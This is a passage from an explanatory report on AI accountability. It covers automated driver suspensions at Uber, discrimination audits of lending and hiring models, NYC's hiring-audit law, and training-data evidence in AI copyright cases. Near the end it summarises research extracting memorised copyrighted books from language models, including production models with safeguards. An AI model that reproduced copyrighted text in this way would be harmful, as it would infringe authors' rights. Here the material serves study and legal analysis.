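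The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, without human involvement. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. So the fine covers breaches of the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to inform people in Article 13. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practices.

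Uber disputes the findings and has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The amount may well change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

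Even if the fine stands, it won't give drivers back the income they lost. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Its involvement supports Kaminski's argument that individual rights can give regulators leads. The drivers' requests for data eventually led to the investigation, but an authority with legal powers was needed to establish what Uber's software had done. People interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, also described explanations as a basis for a group to challenge a whole system when individuals can't challenge the decisions made about them.

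### What experiments and court cases leave out

Participants in the experiments were randomly assigned, so researchers can be fairly sure that the explanation caused any difference they found. But the participants were paid to judge apartments, other people's transactions or imagined loans, and would lose nothing by missing a mistake. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage will probably read the explanation more carefully, but may be too upset or too busy to act on it.

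The court cases involve real stakes but have no comparison group, and the people who bring them are unusually determined and often backed by an organisation. If only about one in twenty people who get an unexplained decision contacts the regulator, we can learn little from the cases about the other nineteen. The drivers won partly because the companies had explained so little, so their victory doesn't show that a better letter would have helped.

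Neither kind of evidence shows whether better explanations lead to more corrected decisions among ordinary applicants, which is what legislators most need to know. The gap is awkward for regulators, who are already writing rules on what explanations should look like. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes an April draft that covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations. In the notice for a May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the Dutch authority said it would publish its guidance later in the year.

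### A trial of competing notices

A regulator could settle much of this with the help of a few large lenders. For several months, they would randomly assign everyone they refused to one of four notices, all of which would meet the local legal minimum. For the loan applicant, the notices might differ like this:

| Notice | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Reasons only | "Missed payments; length of residence" |
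| Reasons and data | The same, plus "Our records show one missed payment, in March, and three years at your address" |
| Reasons and counterfactual | The same reasons, plus "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" |
| Reasons, data and help | The reasons and data, plus a form for correcting each entry and the name of someone who must reply |

The main measure would be the share of all refused applicants in each group who got a wrong decision corrected within six months. It would include applicants who never complained, because those who do may be unusually determined. Independent auditors would then check a random sample of files from each group for unreported mistakes, since otherwise a notice that discouraged complaints could look like a success. The lenders would have to correct those mistakes too.

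The researchers would also ask a random subset of each group whether they thought the decision was fair and what the decision would have been if one figure had been different. They should not ask everyone, because the questions might prompt people to check their files. Regulators should reject a notice that increased trust but reduced the number of errors people found, even though lenders would probably like it.

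The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of refused applicants have a mistake in their file that decided the result, and one in ten of them now gets it corrected, which is 0.5% of everyone refused. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 1%, the researchers would need about 4,700 people per group, or nearly 19,000 in all. A big credit card company could probably find that many quickly. An employer or a small public body couldn't, so the rules for other kinds of decisions might have to be based on results from credit.

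If the notice with the data led to clearly more corrections than the one with reasons only, legislators would have a strong case for making lenders show people their data automatically. If only the notice with the form and a named contact did better, the complaints process would be the obstacle, and better explanation methods wouldn't remove it. If all four did about equally badly, regulators would have good reason to spend more of their money on inspections.

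## Whether explanations can reveal discrimination

A bank accused of marking down immigrants couldn't clear itself by publishing feature attributions that show zero for ethnic origin. The loan formula has no input for origin, so origin would get zero for every applicant, however the formula affected immigrants. Suppose immigrants and native-born applicants have the same average income and number of missed payments, but immigrants have lived at their address for an average of four years and native-born applicants for eight. At two points per year of residence, immigrants score eight points lower on average, and the attributions assign the whole difference to length of residence.

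A nonzero score for origin would be no easier to interpret. The formula uses neither origin nor years in the job. But if the bank added origin to the inputs it explains, one version of Shapley values would assign origin some of the points lost through a short stay, as it did with years in the job.

### Dividing the gap between two groups

Attributions are more useful for dividing up a gap that someone has already measured. Each applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the baseline average:

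Score = baseline average + sum of the applicant's attributions

Average this over each group and subtract one result from the other. The baseline average is the same for everyone, so it cancels:

Gap in average scores = sum over all inputs of (average attribution in group A − average attribution in group B)

When a formula simply adds up points, each term is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the group averages. For the loan formula:

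Gap = 1 × (difference in income) − 10 × (difference in missed payments) + 2 × (difference in years) = 0 − 0 + 2 × 4 = 8

Decomposing the score can expose a problem that the total hides. If immigrants earned 8 thousand more on average, the two groups would have the same average score, and an auditor who compared only the totals would find no difference. The decomposition would show +8 for immigrants on income and −8 on length of residence.

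When inputs interact, the share attributed to each input depends on the baseline. Take the extra rule that deducts 12 points for a missed payment combined with less than four years at an address. Suppose everyone in both groups has missed one payment, but one group has lived at their current address for six years and the other for three. The rule adds 12 points to the gap between the groups. With a baseline of no missed payments and six years at an address, half of those points are attributed to missed payments, although the groups' payment records are identical. With a baseline of one missed payment and six years, all 12 are attributed to length of residence. An auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the results, then try a second one to see whether the main finding changes.

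A gap in scores also doesn't always lead to a gap in decisions. If every native-born applicant scored 64 and every immigrant 56, the bank would approve everyone when the pass mark is 50, but only the native-born applicants when it is 60. The auditor can apply the same subtraction to decisions by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. But with a pass mark, each input's effect on the decision depends on the other inputs, so the choice of baseline matters even for the loan formula.

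### Whether the proxy is justified

The decomposition shows which practice produces the disadvantage, but that is only one of the legal questions, and it can't show whether the bank may keep the practice. EU law on indirect discrimination allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The traditional US test for disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, similarly depends on whether the practice meets a business need that a less harmful one couldn't meet as well.

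For the loan formula, the bank would first have to show that length of residence predicts repayment. Suppose 9% of borrowers with short stays default and 7% of those with long stays. Length of residence itself might explain the difference, but so might immigrant status. Suppose immigrants default 10% of the time and native-born borrowers 6%, regardless of length of residence. If immigrants make up three quarters of short-stay borrowers and one quarter of long-stay borrowers, the overall default rates will still be 9% and 7%. Length of residence would then predict default only because it is correlated with being an immigrant. To rule this out, an auditor has to compare the default rates of short-stay and long-stay borrowers separately among immigrants and among the native-born.

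Even if length of residence passes that test, there may be a better alternative. The auditor could drop it from the formula, move the pass mark so the bank approves the same number of people, and see how many more defaults the new formula would have let through. A replacement input would need the same checks, since the Federal Reserve's warning about proxies covered rent and employment records too. The auditor can do all of this with repayment data and alternative models, without an attribution.

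### Counting outcomes instead

An auditor can find a gap in selection rates without an explanation method, by counting how many people in each group a system selects. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate gives its impact ratio, here 1 for men and 0.8 for women. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact in hiring, but this four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

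If the bank approved 60 of 100 native-born applicants and 42 of 100 immigrants, the impact ratio would be 0.7. The auditor would know to investigate without knowing what was in the formula.

The ratio can also be misleadingly high when a lender approves most applicants. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.91, although it refuses the second group ten times as often. Such lenders should therefore report refusal rates as well.

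### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made outcome audits compulsory for some hiring software from July 2023. An independent auditor must test each covered tool every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

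Employers largely decide whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. An employer can avoid the law by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview.

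*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, only 18 had posted audits and only 13 had posted notices to candidates. These numbers are hard to interpret because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that the researchers suspected employers of withholding bad results. A company's lawyers may think that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit.

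Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. They also note that in the earlier study, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures can be reconciled because one audit reports many ratios. If each of 18 independent ratios had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit would have a 52% chance of containing at least one ratio below 0.8.

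The published numbers are often a poor guide to what an employer's tool does:

- **Borrowed data.** An employer can rely on results pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if few or none of the applicants were its own.
- **Invented data.** About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. In some cases, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.
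- **Missing people.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for most of them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If x applicants gave no answer, the true selection rate for a group lies between these limits:

Selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

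The impact ratio in the example of 100 men and 100 women becomes uncertain if there are also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That share rests on the extreme assumption that all the missing people belong to one group. It fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing people resembled those who had answered.

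### A median that hides the top scores

For tools that score candidates without selecting them, New York's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can miss bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which carries out such audits.

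Suppose five men score 90 and five score 40, while five women score 60 and five score 30. The median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so both impact ratios are 1. But an employer that interviews everyone above 80 would interview five men and no women. The rules would work better if they required impact ratios at each employer's actual cut-off, or at several cut-offs if the employer has no fixed one.

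*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A fair scoring tool can follow a biased advertisement, and recruiters can ignore a biased tool, so the audit's scope may change its result.

### Official audits of the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

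The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a data analysis division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

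New York's experience is weak evidence against outcome audits as a method. Most of the failures come from rules that let employers decide whether to take part, whose data to use and where to publish the results, and from an agency that didn't check. Missing data is a harder problem, because applicants can't reasonably be forced to state their ethnic origin. Legislators elsewhere could at least require a central register of audits, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They found employers posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the earlier results.

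### Tracing a gap to training records

Once an auditor knows that length of residence produces the gap, data attribution can help identify which training records led the model to use it. In a calculation similar to the one for inputs, the auditor estimates how much removing each training record would change each group's average score, then subtracts one group's change from the other's.

Suppose a bank's model predicts default rates from 16 past loans. Four of the eight borrowers with short stays defaulted, and one of the eight with long stays did, so the model predicts a default rate of 50% for short stays and 12.5% for long ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Deleting one of the short-stay defaults lowers the short-stay prediction to three in seven, or 42.9%, and the gap to 30.4 points. Each of those four defaults widens the gap more than any other record does.

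If the bank deleted all four, the model would predict that nobody with a short stay defaults, which the bank knows is false. Records that widen a gap aren't necessarily wrong, so someone has to check them. If the bank finds that one borrower paid on time but staff credited the wrong account, it should correct the record. The prediction then becomes three in eight, or 37.5%, and the gap becomes 25 points.

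Koh and Liang's hospital experiment only located the records behind a model's mistakes. In 2024 Saachi Jain and colleagues at MIT used this kind of tracing to repair models, mostly on image data. They estimated which training examples did most to worsen predictions for the groups for which a model was least accurate, removed those examples and retrained the model. Removing relatively few examples improved accuracy for those groups. The researchers needed to know people's groups only in a separate set of test cases, which is an advantage when most training records lack that information.

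But their aim was equal accuracy, which doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A credit model could predict repayment equally well for immigrants and native-born applicants and still refuse immigrants more often. Data attribution is therefore a good way to look for faulty or unrepresentative records, but it gives little justification for deleting valid ones to make the approval rates match.

### Finding bias inside a language model

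Component attribution can show whether a model has inferred a trait that was not in its input. In early work from 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied this in GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. They gave the model phrases such as "The nurse said that" and measured whether it gave "she" or "he" a higher probability as the next word. Their method was causal mediation analysis, which Zhang and colleagues classify as a form of perturbation.

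Suppose a language model gives "she" an 80% chance after a phrase containing "nurse" and a 20% chance after one containing "man". A researcher runs the "nurse" phrase again but replaces one neuron's value with its value from the "man" phrase. If the chance of "she" falls to 65%, that neuron accounts for 15 points of the 60-point difference. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the gender effect. However, choosing a pronoun is very different from making a hiring decision, and identifying a biased neuron doesn't correct it.

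In 2025, Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview the people behind real IT résumés, changing only the signs of race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and four downloadable models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. After the researchers added details from Meta's careers pages, such as its location and company culture, the racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones, or women over men.

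An employer that had audited the simple version would have concluded that its tool was fair. The bias also appeared when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Removing names from applications, a common safeguard, wouldn't have prevented this bias.

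To correct the models, the researchers looked for a direction in their internal values that separated the two groups. They averaged the values for each group and took the difference. They then shifted every candidate to the midpoint along that direction:

New values = old values − (candidate's position − midpoint) × direction

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages −1, the midpoint is 1, so a candidate at 2.5 moves to 1. The edit moves every candidate to this midpoint and leaves the rest of the internal values unchanged. It ran at every layer and for every word.

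| Test with downloadable models | Gap in interview rates before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with Meta's company details | Up to 11 points | Near zero |
| Race, from college membership or with a highly selective employer | Up to 7.6 points | Typically below 2.5 points |

Across all the tests, the remaining gap was usually under 1 point. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, and changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias.

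Feature attribution cannot show whether a high score for "Morehouse" means that the model valued the college itself or that it inferred the candidate's race. The researchers had found the race direction in separate, artificial examples that signalled race through names, and editing that direction greatly reduced the effect of the colleges. This is good evidence that the model was using the college as a proxy for race.

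It is less clear that an employer could rely on the edit. Karvonen and Marks report that the edits in another 2025 study, by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, only halved the bias in two smaller models and transferred badly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own tests covered two races and two genders and did not include detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Such an employer can still test pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications in 2026.

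### Permission to use sensitive data in the EU

Most of these checks require knowing each applicant's group. The GDPR severely restricts the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, so a European bank may have no lawful way to check for discrimination on those grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can check for disparities by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

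Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, permits the use of special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk. The European Union explains in the recitals that biases can also come from a deployer's actions, citing scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example.

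An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must secure the sensitive data, record why it needed them, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended. The use must be "strictly necessary", whereas the Commission had proposed only "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas.

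Karvonen and Marks found their race direction with synthetic data, so an employer that wanted to make the same repair might struggle to show that it needed data on real people's ethnic origin. But synthetic data can't show whether the employer turns away more of its actual applicants from one group.

The ban on access by other parties could complicate independent audits. If an outside auditor counts as another party, the bank may have to run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only the totals. Because the bank must also delete the data, it may need to collect them again to check a year later whether its correction worked.

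Article 4a doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, so a bank that would prefer not to know whether it disadvantages immigrants can leave the article's permission unused. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty under Article 10, but for credit and hiring it starts only in December 2027. According to the recitals, providers should be able to use the Article 4a permission earlier to prepare.

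### Disparate impact in US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, under which a lender's neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

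The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* connects the rule to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. It also argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

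Private borrowers can still sue, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. Courts don't have to defer to it, because the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024. In hiring, by contrast, an agency can't remove disparate impact liability by changing a rule, because Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991.

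If the new interpretation stands, an eight-point gap from length of residence won't by itself make the loan formula unlawful under the Act. A borrower would have to show that the bank chose the input to disadvantage immigrants. Attributions don't show why someone chose an input, so the bank's emails and its record of rejected alternatives would be better evidence. A decomposition would matter mainly if the bank had seen it and kept using the formula anyway.

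Lenders may also stop looking for less harmful models. Under the old rule, a bank had a reason to search for them before someone sued. Now a careful internal audit could offer less protection while producing a document that a plaintiff might use to argue that the bank knew about the gap.

### Which tool to use at each stage

An auditor of the loan formula, or of the neural network that replaced it, could proceed in this order:

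| Stage | Question | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Do groups get different results? | Selection and refusal rates, with limits for missing data |
| Location | Which inputs account for the difference? | Decomposition of the gap, with a baseline fixed in advance |
| Confirmation | Does changing the trait or the suspected proxy change decisions? | Pairs of applications that differ in one respect |
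| Justification | Does the input predict the outcome within each group, and is there a less harmful alternative? | Repayment or performance data, and rival models |
| Source | Did faulty or unrepresentative records cause it? | Data attribution, followed by a check of the records |
| Repair | Can the developer remove the effect? | A changed formula or corrected data; component editing for a neural network |
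| Follow-up | Did the repair work on new applicants? | Selection and refusal rates again |

The auditor should normally start with outcomes, because they are easy to count and a lender can't change them by choosing another explanation method. But if the effects of a proxy and an advantage might cancel out in the model, the decomposition is worth running even if the totals match.

The bank might fix the loan formula just by dropping the points for length of residence. If the two groups have the same spread of incomes and missed payments, and the bank moves the pass mark to keep its total of 102 approvals from 200 applicants, it will approve 51 people from each group. The bank will need a few years to find out whether those 102 borrowers repay as reliably as the old ones did.

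## Whether training-data explanations can settle copyright questions

The author whose book may have been used to train the bank's memo-writing model needs to establish whether the developer used the book, whether the model stores it, and whether it contributed to something the model wrote. Each question requires different evidence, and a developer may well have used a book that its model can't reproduce at all.

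### What developers have to publish

EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that use. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect these opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

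The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form providers use for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". Providers give the amount of data in broad bands and name the large public datasets they used. For websites they scraped themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed material, they need only state that they have licences and for what kind of content. They don't have to list individual works.

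If the book was in a well-known public dataset, the author may be able to look it up there. But if the developer scraped it from the author's own website, along with ten million other sites, the author's site may not be among the million the developer has to list. The disclosure duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2025). Models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

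Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems released in 2022 or later to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether any of the content is under copyright. A developer that trained on much of the internet can truthfully answer yes to the last question, but an author can't learn from that answer whether a particular book was used.

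A summary is most useful when the data behind it are public. Hugging Face, for example, filled in the EU form for SmolLM3, a small model trained mainly on datasets anyone can download and search. Few commercial developers release their training data.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, thinks rightsholders can use the EU summaries to check whether developers respect their opt-outs, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). This seems optimistic. A summary might show that a developer scraped a publisher's website, but normally not which pages it copied or whether the opt-out was already in place.

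### Was the book in the training set?

A developer that kept its training text can search it for a particular book. Outsiders have to use a membership test to infer whether the model was trained on the book. These tests rely on the fact that models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. But models also assign a high probability to any text that is easy to predict, such as a recipe or a standard contract.

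One of the strongest tests of whether a model was trained on a text involves training many extra models, some with the text and some without. The test then checks which group's probabilities for the text are closer to the suspect model's. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this test on models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. It worked, but in practical settings its AUC for telling training texts from other texts stayed below 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5). An author making a copyright claim would also need the money to train the extra models and data close to the developer's.

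Tests that need less computation do worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and the order in which they used it. The researchers took each model shortly before the end of its first pass through the data and compared texts it had already trained on with texts it had not yet reached. Both sets came from the same collection. Otherwise, a test could appear to succeed just by picking up that the training texts are older. As a check, the researchers tried to tell the two sets apart from word counts alone and got an AUC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

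None of the membership tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5, the level of random guessing, on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. By another measure, the best result was on the smallest model, where one test caught about 2.5% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the author initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the book, a positive result from this test would raise that chance to 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1), or 71%. A negative result would barely change it, because the test misses more than 97% of training texts. The test did worse on larger models.

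The researchers note that tests might still work on particular kinds of training text. Authors can also add text to their work in advance to make its use in training easier to detect. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues inserted made-up sequences into books before training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They could detect long sequences repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75, but not medium-length ones repeated 100 times. A website could hide such sequences from human readers, but a developer that removes repeated text would probably remove them too, and they can't help with books already on sale.

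### Does the model store the book?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. In extraction, a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy. This is the usual way to prove memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual passage by chance.

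Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

Probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts. That threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

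They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, all the way through the book. The share of the book's characters that fall within passages above a chosen probability is its coverage. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
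|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on both books, so failing to extract a book is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. Averages can also mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection of pirated books that contained these two, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer that quotes the average in court therefore hasn't shown how much of a particular plaintiff's book the model memorised.

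Cooper and colleagues also checked for false alarms by running the test on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft didn't train on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only memorised passages were famous ones that the book quotes, such as verses from the King James Bible. A match on such a passage shows that the model stores the words, but not that the developer copied them from Coates's book.

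Commercial models with safeguards also memorise books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering large amounts of copyrighted text from four of them, including near-verbatim copies of four whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Image models can store training data too, though apparently less often. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. They found about a hundred near-copies. Pictures that appear many times in the data are the most likely to be memorised, so the rate for an ordinary photograph should be much lower.

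### Did the book contribute to this output?

Suppose the bank's model writes a memo with a paragraph on small bakeries that resembles one in the author's book. Of the three methods, only data attribution is meant to measure whether the book contributed to that paragraph. Nobody will retrain a model that cost tens of millions just to leave out one book, so researchers have to estimate the book's effect.

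Influence functions worked well on Koh and Liang's small models but had to be adapted for language models, which Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023 for models of several sizes. The most influential training texts often shared phrases with the output for the smaller models, but tended to share its theme instead for the largest. For example, when a model discusses the survival of machines, a story about survival may score highly even if it shares no sentences with the output.

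TRAK, another method from 2023, is a substitute for Datamodels that takes less computation. Datamodels requires training models on many subsets of the data, while TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. As Zhang and colleagues explain, TRAK approximates the model with a simpler one whose best weights are easy to find. It also compresses the gradients to save memory. Its inventors tested it on image classifiers and fairly small language models, so those results are weak evidence of how accurate it would be on a commercial chatbot.

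The best large-scale test comes from Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google, who in 2024 traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model to a collection of 160 billion tokens. They asked the model for facts, such as where someone was born, and looked for the training passages responsible. Keyword search was better than their influence scores at finding passages that stated the fact. The highly influential passages often didn't state the fact, even though they made the model more likely to get it right. They might, for instance, have taught the model which birthplaces usually go with which names.

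A high influence score doesn't show copying. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or a general style, while an influence score combines the effects of all of these. The author's book might get the highest score for the bakery paragraph because it explained cash flow clearly, and anyone is free to learn from that explanation.

A low score doesn't rule out copying either. Leave-one-out attribution underestimates the influence of duplicated texts, so if a model learned a poem from two websites, each page may get a low score even though the model can recite the poem. A score also applies to only one output. A novel might contribute nothing to a loan memo even though the model has stored the whole novel in its parameters, and the developer might have infringed copyright just by downloading the novel.

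OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the matching documents within seconds. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2025 for its OLMo models, whose training data are public and run to about 4.6 trillion tokens. It doesn't estimate influence, so it can't show that the model got a phrase from a particular document, and it misses close paraphrases. But word-for-word overlap is much closer than an influence score to what a court needs to see in a copyright case, and anyone can check it by reading the two texts.

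### What courts have looked at

More than a hundred lawsuits in the United States accuse generative AI companies of infringing copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. The main rulings so far, there and in Europe, have depended on several kinds of evidence:

| Case | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics that the chatbot reproduced | Infringement in the model and its outputs; not final when OpenAI announced plans to appeal |
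| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Close imitations of six songs; how Suno got the recordings | Infringement in training, model and outputs |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | How the model stores information | Model not an infringing copy; judge later allowed an appeal |
| *Bartz v Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | How Anthropic got the books | Training was fair use, a library of pirated books wasn't; $1.5 billion settlement |
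| *Kadrey v Meta*, California, June 2025 | Harm to the market for the books | Training was fair use on the evidence the authors presented |
| *Like Company v Google*, Court of Justice | Whether Google's chatbot reused news articles | Advocate General's opinion in November 2026; judgment still to come |

None of these courts needed an influence score. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple prompts. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). The lyrics were in the training data, and the court thought them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored only as probability values spread over many parameters. It also rejected OpenAI's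 argument that users were responsible for the outputs.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy. The extraction experiments count against part of this objection. A model that can output most of a novel has more than a theoretical ability to reconstruct it, and the same test finds no memorisation of novels the model was never trained on. The objection is stronger for a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts, which the researchers would count as memorised but an ordinary user is unlikely to see.

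The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court in *GEMA v Suno* compared a model's memorisation to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail but still count as copies. The court heard research on extraction and found that Suno had got the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

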